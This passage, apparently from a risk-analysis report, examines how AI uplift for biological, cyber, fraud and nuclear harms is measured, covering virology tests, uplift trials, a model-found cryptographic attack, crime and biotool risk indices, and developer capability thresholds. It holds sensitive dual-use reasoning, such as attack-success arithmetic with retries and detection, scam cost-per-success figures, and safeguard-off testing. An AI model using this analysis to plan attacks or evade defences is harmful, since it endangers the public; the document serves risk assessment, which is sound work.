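The best-known written test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions on practical virology, some with images. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported in 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level biologists at laboratory troubleshooting.

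Newer models score far above the experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 on the VCT, against an expert average of 0.221. The test no longer separates the leading models well. Claude Mythos 5 outscored Claude Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on an updated version of the test, but Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the older version.

No user takes part in the test, so a model scoring 2.6 times as well as an expert does not mean that its user would do 2.6 times as well as an expert. The person who wrote the question has already noticed the problem and described it clearly, while a beginner with a failed experiment might not know which details to mention.

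Uplift studies with human participants deal with some of this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of written and computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

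The assisted novices still did worse than the models did on their own, so they must sometimes have failed to get the right answer from the model or rejected it when they had it. A test of the model alone would overestimate what these users could do, even on written tasks.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI built it because older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be much clearer than what a scientist normally sees. The new benchmark is closer to everyday laboratory work than earlier written tests, but it still doesn't measure whether anyone can do the physical work.

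### Planning exercises

Anthropic also runs trials in which people write a plan for a whole project. It describes these trials in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to make. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

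| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet. But the best of their protocols still had two critical failures, and Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. AI therefore helped a good deal in reducing errors, but it didn't increase the number of working protocols, which stayed at zero. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out, since the work is difficult for experts too.

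The groups are also small. The biologists who used Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who used the older Opus 4.5. The comparison isn't exact, because the Opus 4.6 group had three days to fit in their 16 hours and the Opus 4.5 group had four. A gap of one error between groups of ten is probably too small to support much of a conclusion about the models.

In a related trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged none of the plans to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model elaborated on unworkable ideas without challenging them, which might leave an inexperienced user worse off than with no advice.

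By September, the experts who tested Mythos 5.1 had given its help with biology a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, which means help at the level of a world-leading specialist. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

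Anthropic also asked five teams to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in two teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that AI can make up for much of a lack of specialist knowledge when planning. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show how large the uplift was.

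Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 might meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so it applied safeguards. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, notes that this second conclusion depends mostly on exercises with human testers, in which models showed weak judgement and few original ideas. These weaknesses matter, but they are harder to score consistently than answers to a multiple-choice test.

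The newest results are from November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, so the 15-day estimate implies that the model made them about seven and a half times as fast.

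That would be a large uplift in time, but nobody timed a comparison group, and a longer report takes longer to reproduce even if it is no better. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but this is weak evidence because people who had help are poor judges of how they would have done without it. In the Active Site trial, the internet-only group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the people who had AI became less convinced that it had helped. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's judgement on biology but complains that the company hasn't said what score would have changed its decision.

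### Why the three kinds of evidence disagree

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the two studies of novices, which found roughly a fourfold gain on paper and no significant gain at the bench. Both results can be accurate because the studies measure different parts of the same project, and a simple calculation can produce both.

Suppose a procedure involves ten decisions, and a beginner gets each one right 60 percent of the time without AI and 90 percent of the time with it. On a written test of these decisions, scores would rise by a factor of 1.5. The chance of getting all ten right would rise from 0.6 percent to 35 percent, nearly a sixtyfold increase. Now suppose the procedure also requires a manual skill that only one beginner in twenty can manage. The chance of success would then rise from 0.03 percent to 1.7 percent. A trial with 77 people in each group would expect about one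 success with AI and none without, a difference that no statistical test could distinguish from luck.

A written test can understate AI's effect on a long series of decisions and overstate its effect on the finished work. A planning exercise covers the decisions but not the manual skill. A hands-on trial covers both, but if almost everyone fails, it can't detect even a large change in the chance of success.

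The Active Site trial also left out some of the difficulty of a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let people work on them separately instead of as one continuous project. The trial's 5 or 6 percent completion rate is therefore not an estimate of how many beginners could make a virus. On the other hand, a determined person might spend longer than the trial's eight weeks.

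The gap between planning and practical work also affects trained scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere. Inexperience with AI or biology therefore can't fully explain the disappointing laboratory results.

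An accessibility ranking should use each kind of evidence for the step it covers. Written tests and planning exercises can inform the estimate for planning, and trials like Active Site's can inform the estimate for practical work. An analyst who applied the fourfold gain on written questions to a whole biological attack would repeat the mistake of those who treated "know-how" as the ability to build a bomb.

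### Computer intrusion

Cyber evaluations come closer to the real activity because an AI model can do most of the work itself. Evaluators often express a model's ability as a task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The same task length implies very different uplift for different actors. A model with a task length of four hours can save a professional half a working day, but it can also let someone with no training do work they could not otherwise have done.

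A program that completes a task only half the time may still carry out an intrusion, because it can try again within minutes. If the intrusion required five such tasks in a row, a single run would succeed about 3 percent of the time. With ten tries at each task, the chance of completing all five would be over 99 percent, provided that the tries are independent and nobody notices the failures.

Tests on simulated networks are weakest on that last condition, because the networks may have no staff looking for intruders. If each failed try had a 10 percent chance of alerting a defender who then ended the attack, the attacker's chance of success would fall to 62 percent, even with unlimited tries. With a 50 percent chance of an alert, the chance of success would fall to 13 percent. Test results should therefore include how often the model failed and how visible those failures were, as well as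 whether it reached its target.

Models are improving quickly on these tests. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its September system card, including one based on the Firefox browser. These results compare models with each other and don't measure people's performance, so they show how much the tool has improved but are only weak evidence of how much an attacker would gain. A group that already employs good hackers, for example, may mainly work faster.

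### What an expert result cost

Few published results report the cost of expert-level work by AI. One appears in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes how Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review for a possible American standard. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental, and nobody had put it into use.

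Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage charges. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack but are much weaker than their designers believed.

The one Anthropic researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of cryptography that HAWK uses. The model read the literature, developed the idea, ran the experiments and built a way to check the result. Several copies worked together, and one abandoned the key idea too early, but another later made it work. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas and which software to use for checking.

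The independent cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. That makes it less impressive mathematically but more worrying as a sign of how accessible such attacks are, because a patient search with existing tools might find weaknesses in many other systems.

On the RAND scale of attackers, $100,000 is ten times the budget of a lone professional and a tenth of the budget of a crime syndicate. But a syndicate's budget might buy fewer than ten such results, because the $100,000 leaves out the researcher's salary and the cost of building the software that ran the model. Anthropic also chose to publish its strongest attacks, and the cost of a success should include the searches that found nothing. If ten searches cost $100,000 each and two succeeded, each success would have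 cost $500,000.

Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. Anthropic spent a similar sum on an attack against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model worked on it for about a week, and the researcher at first had to argue against its claim that the problem was impossible. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to confirm because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

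This difference probably extends to other harms. Someone with a plausible but wrong idea for a computer intrusion can often discover the mistake quickly by trying it. In a biology laboratory, it may take weeks to find out that an idea is wrong, and a beginner may not recognise the failure even then. AI that produces many ideas of uneven quality is therefore likely to give more uplift where ideas are quick and easy to check.

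The price also goes out of date quickly. The work on AES produced a billion tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the output would cost $40,000, plus a charge for the text the model reads. A newer model might need fewer tokens, or solve a harder problem with the same number.

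The HAWK result lacks a control group for measuring uplift, because nobody gave a similar researcher 60 hours and $100,000 to spend on other help. The experts who reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness are a rough substitute, though they may have spent much of that time on other proposals.

### Fraud and the cost of an attempt

Fraudsters can make thousands of attempts, so the cost of an attempt matters as much as its chance of success. A controlled study can send comparable people messages written by a person or by an AI system, record how many respond as the sender wanted, and record what each message cost to produce. The basic measure is then

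cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success per attempt

Suppose, using invented figures, that a human-written scam message costs $4 and works 5 percent of the time, while an AI-written one costs 5 cents and works 4 percent of the time. The AI messages work only 0.8 times as often, but the cost per success falls from $80 to $1.25, a factor of 64. A study that compared only success rates would conclude that AI had made the fraud slightly harder and would miss the uplift.

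Later steps can make that saving a much smaller share of the total cost, as they can in biology. If moving the stolen money without getting caught costs $200 per success, the total falls only from $280 to about $201, or 28 percent. AI might reduce that cost too, but the experiment with the messages can't show whether it does. Most studies of this kind also measure only clicks or replies, and many people who click on a message would never send money.

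Impersonation by voice or video needs a different comparison because the alternative to AI is often a skilled performer, not a cheaper message. For some targets, nobody could imitate the person well enough before AI, so the success rate without AI is close to zero and the ratio of success rates with and without it has little meaning. The difference between the two rates, together with the cost of a call, would be more useful.

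Researchers can't ethically steal from their participants, and people who know they are in an experiment may be unusually suspicious. Using simulated victims avoids the ethical problem. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards removed, could run an influence campaign against simulated targets. The model scored in the range that the company associates with a harmful level of manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the score was close to the test's maximum and simulated people may be easier to fool than real ones.

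### How far to trust an uplift trial

Whether safeguards are on can matter as much as which model people use. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards, while Mythos relaxes some of them for approved customers. When Fable 5 blocks a request, a weaker model answers it, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains. With its safeguards on, Fable 5 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card for the models.

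A trial with the safeguards off measures what someone could do with a stolen model or a reliable way around its restrictions, while a trial with them on measures what an ordinary customer could do. An analyst needs both figures, plus an estimate of how many people in each tier can get past the safeguards. A trial with the safeguards off can still understate the uplift. Anthropic found that even its model versions without safeguards sometimes refused biology questions or answered them badly.

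Safeguards can also change after the trial. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology. The 85 percent figure doesn't measure any change in the model's danger, but a July trial of the safeguarded model would not describe the product offered under the same name in September.

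Users also vary in how much they use AI. In the Active Site trial, some participants hardly used the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the quickest way to get help. Those who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, which weakens the case that low use led the trial to underestimate uplift. Four hours of training may have been too little, or the models of 2025 may not have been able to help much more.

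The skill people gain from AI may also disappear when they lose access to it. In an experiment with 573 people, described in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their training. These consultants did better than colleagues without it but worse than expert data scientists. Afterwards, the researchers found no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions on their own. If the same is true of harmful projects, closing a user's account partway through could remove most of the uplift, unless the user had a copy of the model.

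The comparison group determines what the uplift means. Active Site's comparison group used an internet from which its researchers had removed AI, while Anthropic uses its fixed 2023 baseline. Suppose 4 percent of people succeed with ordinary search, 8 percent with last year's model and 10 percent with this year's. This year's model has an uplift of 2.5 over search but 1.25 over last year's model. A company deciding whether to release it could honestly quote either figure, but the larger one measures how far AI has lowered the barrier altogether, and the smaller one measures what the new release adds if people can still use the old one.

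Sample size is a harder problem. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent. Active Site's groups were less than a fifth of that size. Easier tasks would need fewer participants, but they would be less like the work that stops most people. Tracking progress through each stage, as Hong and colleagues did, is probably the best compromise, although people who get further do not always finish.

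By the time a large trial's results are published, the models it tested are usually out of date. The Active Site trial began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The results appeared in February 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. The trial remains the best evidence of what beginners could do with the models of mid-2025, but an analyst estimating what they can do now should treat its upper limit of 2.62 as out of date.

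## Rankings and indices of AI-enabled harm that already exist

Researchers and AI companies have built several schemes for ranking AI-enabled harm. No published test shows that any of them can predict which harms people will commit, so nobody can yet judge them by their forecasts, the way Bell judged the nuclear models. But anyone can examine what the schemes measure and how they combine those measurements, and doing so reveals some of the same faults as in the nuclear checklists.

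In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) simulate how AI might help states hide a nuclear weapons programme. The other schemes cover crime, biology and the AI models that companies release.

| Scheme | What it ranks | Indicators | Rule for combining them | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL crime ranking (2020) | Crimes | Experts' ratings of harm, profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat | The lower of two sums | Agreement between six groups |
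| Global Risk Index (2025) | AI tools for biology | Misuse-relevant capability; maturity and availability | A composite score, then three bands | Outsiders can't repeat the scoring, because the tools are unnamed |
| Proliferation simulation (2025) | Scenarios | Scores for hiding and detecting a weapons programme | The difference between the scores | Varying the assumptions |
| Developers' capability thresholds | AI models | Test results and expert opinion | The company's judgement | Some outside reviews |

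### A crime ranking from 2019

In February 2019, University College London held a two-day workshop to rank crimes that AI might make possible, mostly within the following 15 years. Of the 31 participants, 14 came from universities, 10 from police, defence and other public bodies, and 7 from companies.

They worked in six groups and rated the crimes on four questions: how much harm a crime would do, how far it would achieve the criminal's aim ("profit"), how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to defeat. For each question, a group arranged the crimes on a grid with one place at each end and four in the middle column, so it could not call everything serious. The organisers averaged the groups' ratings, put the four questions on a common scale and combined them:

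threat = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents its impact. Taking the lower of the two means that a crime ranks high only if it is likely to succeed and would do serious harm.

Audio and video impersonation came top, with high ratings on all four questions. The rest of the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing messages, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Forgery of art and music came last. (The published results count 18 crimes, although the write-up describes 20.)

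The ranking's best feature is that it rated achievability and harm separately, because a single danger score would have hidden how the two differ. Delegates thought tailored phishing was highly achievable but only slightly more harmful than average, while crashing a financial market would do great harm but was very hard to achieve.

The formula still adds the ratings within each bracket, however, so a high rating can make up for a low one. Suppose a crime is almost impossible to commit (achievability −2) but would also be almost impossible to stop (difficulty of defeat +2). The sum is 0, which means average likelihood. Although hardly anyone could commit the crime, a high impact would place it above a crime that was slightly below average on all four questions.

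Something similar probably happened with attacks using driverless vehicles. Delegates expected the barriers and traffic restrictions that already stop ordinary vehicles to stop driverless ones too, so they scored these attacks low on difficulty of defeat. The attacks still ranked in the top six, presumably because delegates rated them highly achievable. That rating was a guess, since fully driverless vehicles were not yet available and an attacker would have to override their safety systems.

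The ratings are also purely relative, so if AI made every crime on the list twice as easy, the groups would fill in their grids exactly as before. Repeating the exercise each year would show which crimes had moved up or down the order, but not whether crime in general had become easier. Because the delegates rated achievability without naming an actor tier, a reader can't tell whether "achievable" means achievable for a teenager or for a well-funded gang.

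Delegates sometimes identified a bottleneck. In ordinary blackmail, for example, the limiting factor is getting hold of compromising material cheaply enough to make the crime worthwhile, and they thought AI could do this by searching through large amounts of personal data. But the scoring had no way to record this reasoning. Recent news probably had some influence on the scores too. A story about a new AI text generator broke during the workshop and seemed to confirm that AI-written fake news was achievable.

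Later evidence partly supports the ranking. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), from the British security research centre CETaS, found that criminals were still at an early stage of using AI but that AI-enabled crime was accelerating. It singled out financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. Phishing was near the top of the UCL list, and impersonation is useful for several kinds of fraud. But the list did not include child sexual abuse material, because nobody had suggested it for ranking.

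### The Global Risk Index for biological tools

Biological tools are AI models, mostly not chatbots, built for specialist work such as designing proteins. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which ranks these tools by their potential for misuse.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) defines eight categories of tools, from protein engineering to vaccine design, and identifies 1,131 tools. It scores 57 of the most advanced on their misuse-relevant capabilities and on their maturity and availability, then uses a composite score to place each tool in one of three bands.

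| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The 23 percent describes only the 57 tools that the team scored, which it picked because they were advanced. The 13 Red tools are about 1 percent of all 1,131. The true share of dangerous tools could be higher than 1 percent, since nobody scored the other 1,074, but it is probably well below 23 percent. Applying the 23 percent to biological AI tools in general would drop the condition that the tools were advanced, just as later writers dropped a condition when they cited ElBaradei's 40 countries.

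Scoring availability separately is a clear improvement on rating capability alone. Google DeepMind restricts its AlphaProteo protein-design model to selected researchers, while other developers let anyone download their tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that 8 of the 13 tools with high misuse potential (61.5 percent) were fully open source. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards, so most of these tools have nothing built in to limit what someone with a copy can do.

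The final composite loses some of this information. If it were a simple sum of two scores from 0 to 10, a hypothetical powerful tool that its developer keeps restricted might get 9 for capability and 2 for availability, while a weaker one that anyone can download might get 4 and 7. Both would total 11, but the first requires good security and the second requires a decision about whether a public tool does enough harm to matter. A more sophisticated rule would still produce some ties, so users need to see both scores.

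This index is the AI scheme most like Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of nuclear plants. It covers particular sensitive capabilities rather than broad resources such as the number of biology graduates, so it avoids the fault that put Colombia level with the most capable countries. But an enrichment plant makes the material that a bomb needs, whereas a biological tool makes a prediction or a design. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend-style research contest, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out that protein designs come before any physical material exists. Someone still has to do the laboratory work. If laboratory work is the bottleneck for most actors, a tool could deserve its Red rating and still leave them little closer to a weapon.

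A tool's risk can also change while the tool itself stays the same. Zakaria warns that connecting specialist tools to general-purpose AI, which can plan and operate them, could make misuse easier. A novice who couldn't use a protein-design program alone might manage with a chatbot running it. Scoring each tool separately leaves this out, just as counting reprocessing plants doesn't show whether a country has a reactor to supply them.

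Outsiders can't check the scores because, as Manlangit and colleagues note, the index doesn't name its 57 tools. They take this to be a deliberate precaution, which seems reasonable, because a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to cause harm. But to study how governments regulate protein-engineering tools, Manlangit and colleagues had to assemble a substitute list from Epoch AI's data on 361 models, and they admit that it leaves out some influential ones. The nuclear dataset names every plant, so other researchers can look up an entry and dispute it.

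The index also goes out of date quickly. When the team did its research, most of the 57 tools had come out within the previous 18 months. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes existing assessments as mostly static and descriptive, and announces a continuously updated successor. Software will find new tools and screen them, and experts will then review the most important ones. Summaries will be public, and trusted government users will also see the details. This could deal with both the secrecy and the outdated scores, provided that some of the people with access are independent enough to disagree with the scores.

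Another scheme for biology, in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), includes severity as well, assigning tiers according to capability, accessibility and consequences together. A moderate tier could therefore mean an easy route to a small harm or a very difficult route to a catastrophe. The paper describes its tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system. It also stresses that the same capability can belong in different tiers depending on how people use it, which is a good reason to rate uses and actors as well as tools.

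### A simulated race between hiding and detection

Allison and Herzog divide the relevant technologies into two groups. "Proliferation-enabling" technologies, such as AI models, 3D printing and simulation software, help a state to build a nuclear weapon or conceal the work. "Detection-enhancing" technologies, such as satellites and software that searches trade records, help others to notice. The model follows the balance between them over ten years:

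1. Hiding starts with a score of 20 and detection with 50. The difference, hiding minus detection, is the Relative Advantage Index, which starts at −30.
2. The hiding score grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in jumps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis.
3. A formula turns the gap between the scores into a chance of detection.
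4. States start secret weapons programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up over the decade, gives the expected number of undetected attempts.

The formula in the third step is

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

An earlier version of the formula in the same paper has the sign reversed, which would make a programme easier to detect as its hiding score rose. The version here fits the text. The chance of detection is 89 percent when hiding is 5 points behind detection and 21 percent when it is 5 points ahead. Because the chance drops sharply over this range, the result depends mainly on the date when hiding overtakes detection.

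In the slowest of the three AI scenarios, that happens after about 6.3 years. Multiplying the remaining 3.7 years by 0.05 attempts a year and by a 90 percent chance of escaping gives 0.17 expected attempts, which matches the published figure. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − e^(−0.17), or 16 percent.

Allison and Herzog also simulate a "moonshot", in which governments make three larger improvements in detection, starting in year 1. In another variation, states become up to four times as likely to make an attempt once hiding is far ahead of detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

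| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, opportunistic states | Moonshot, opportunistic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

They conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI advances at a moderate pace. If it advances very fast, governments would do better to control the technology itself or to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

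Most of the inputs behind these percentages are assumptions. Nobody measured the starting scores of 20 and 50, which represent a general view that detection is well ahead today. If detection started at 60 instead, hiding would overtake it after about 8.3 years in the slowest scenario, and the expected number of attempts would fall by about half, to 0.08. Allison and Herzog say their results are robust to the starting gap, which may be true of the order of the scenarios but isn't true of the percentages.

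The growth rates have more evidence behind them, but it comes from other technologies and doesn't measure how well a state can hide an enrichment plant. The slowest rate assumes a doubling every three years, in line with the spread of 3D printing and similar technologies. The middle one is based on the pace of progress in computer chips and the 25 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. The fastest is based on a reported seven-month doubling in some AI capabilities.

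The attempt rate has the best support. It is based on the assumption that ten capable states each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret programme, which gives 0.05 attempts a year in total. As a check, Allison and Herzog count four secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024. Two of these had begun before 1991, and the other two give a rate of 0.06 a year over the 34 years, close to the assumed rate. But two cases are very few, and the count leaves out any programmes that nobody discovered.

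The near-zero risk in the best scenario also depends on stopping at ten years. By then, the moonshot has raised detection to 82, and hiding has reached about 80. With no further upgrades, hiding would overtake detection about four months later.

At least one of the paper's sensitivity results looks wrong. The paper reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk when AI advances fastest. But in the formula above, the chance of escaping detection is always proportional to one minus that minimum, so the risk would fall by only about 6 percent. This matters because the paper recommends raising the minimum as one of the two most effective policies.

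A more basic problem with the model as a measure of latency is that one score covers both building a bomb and hiding the work. An AI system that helps engineers design a weapon does not necessarily help them conceal a plant. The model also has no step at which a programme fails for technical reasons, although most of the projects Hymans counted after 1970 failed. Fissile material, the real bottleneck, appears only as the ceiling of 120, which Allison and Herzog themselves call a stylised proxy.

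They disagree with Montgomery, who expects poor organisation and missing tacit knowledge to limit what new technologies can do for weapons programmes. They argue that general-purpose AI is already widespread, so states will have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison makes quick adoption more plausible, but those hobbyists already had the practical skill the army needed, and few countries have a similar pool of amateurs who can run centrifuges.

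Allison and Herzog say the index is a way to organise thinking, not a prediction. It is useful for that, particularly because it treats defence as something that changes over time. Most measures of uplift cover only what the attacker gains, although defenders can use the same models. An estimate of how accessible a computer intrusion is should therefore state the target's defences as well as the attacker's AI system.

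### Capability thresholds as scales

AI developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which the developers promise stronger safeguards. The table lists Anthropic's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, from its July 2026 policy, alongside thresholds that OpenAI published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind published in September 2025.

| Framework | Actor | What the AI model would help the actor do | Baseline |
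|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with a basic technical background | Make a known weapon | AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, upper | A well-resourced team | Do work that needs one of a few hundred leading specialists | AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Experts | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | Not stated |
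| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Set scenarios |

These scales are ordinal, so they rank models without measuring how far apart they are. A model just below a threshold may be almost as helpful as one just above it, and two models above it may differ enormously. Each harm also has its own scale, so crossing one threshold for biology and another for hacking does not show which harm is now easier to commit.

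Most of the thresholds name both an actor and a task, which is their main advantage over the nuclear checklists. An evaluator can ask whether a person with a science degree could make a known weapon with the model's help, which is the kind of conditional question Sagan wanted researchers to ask about states. But none of the thresholds specifies a probability of success, so two evaluators could disagree about whether a fivefold increase in a tiny chance counts as meaningful help.

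Some thresholds target a bottleneck. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns scarce specialists, and OpenAI's threshold for hacking depended on whether a model removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. This is much better than testing a model's general scientific ability, provided that the company has correctly identified the hardest step.

Companies also tend to act before they are sure. Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Mythos 5.1 because the model might meaningfully help someone with a basic background, which is weaker than finding that it does. Such caution is sensible in a safety policy, but it means that a list of models above a threshold partly reflects how cautious each company is, and treating the list as a set of measurements would be a mistake.

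The frameworks handle severity differently. In 2025 OpenAI limited its framework to risks of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It assessed what a model could do separately, which kept severity and accessibility apart. Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" combines them, so a model could cross the threshold by making a rare attack more likely or a common one more damaging.

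OpenAI's minimum level of harm also excludes most everyday crime. Its 2025 framework had no threshold for fraud by voice or video impersonation, the crime that the UCL delegates had ranked first.

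## Building an accessibility ranking: a worked example

The example below ranks five broad harms by how likely four kinds of actor are to succeed at them, with and without AI. Almost all the scores are invented, so the ranking is not evidence about the real world. It does show how much of such a ranking depends on the arithmetic and how much on guesses.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, is a precedent for this kind of table. It rates 38 ways of stealing an AI model's weights on a scale of 1 to 5 for each of five levels of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, showed them draft scores and then held workshops to debate them. The final scores roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions, except that RAND rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible if real attackers had already done it.

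### Harms, actors and stages

Each harm needs a definition of success:

- Voice-clone fraud: stealing $10,000 by imitating someone's voice. Without AI, a human impersonator makes the calls.
- Ransomware: locking a company's data and collecting at least one ransom.
- Disruption of critical infrastructure: cutting off a service to 10,000 people for a day through a computer attack.
- Biological attack: making at least ten people seriously ill.
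- Nuclear device: building one that works.

The individual has a basic technical education, $10,000 and one year. The small group has ten people, $1 million and one year. The organisation has 200 people, $100 million and five years. The state has thousands of staff, billions of dollars and ten years, but starts without fissile material.

An attempt means a whole project, during which the actor can try many times. This makes ransomware look much easier than it would if the index counted each attack separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a ten-person gang without AI has a 6.4 percent chance of completing the technical steps of one attack on a smaller company, and that about 30 percent of victims then pay. A single attack therefore has about a 1.9 percent chance of bringing in money. But the paper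 also estimates that such a gang makes about 200 attacks a year, which would bring in nearly four payments.

The four stages are knowledge, materials or access, execution, and avoiding detection. Avoiding detection here means that nobody stops the project before it succeeds. Each stage's score is the chance of completing it, given that the earlier stages were completed.

### Where published figures help

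Published figures can guide a few of the scores. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), AI agents completed common scams in 36 percent of tests, at an average cost of under $0.75 per success. At that price, the individual's $10,000 would pay for more than 13,000 successes, so the cost of the calls is not a barrier. The success rate is less useful because, for many of the scams, most failures happened when the software misheard something, so the rate is little guide to how often a wary person would be fooled. According to *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), other studies have established that AI phone scams are feasible and can run at scale but did not examine how authentic the voices seem to listeners.

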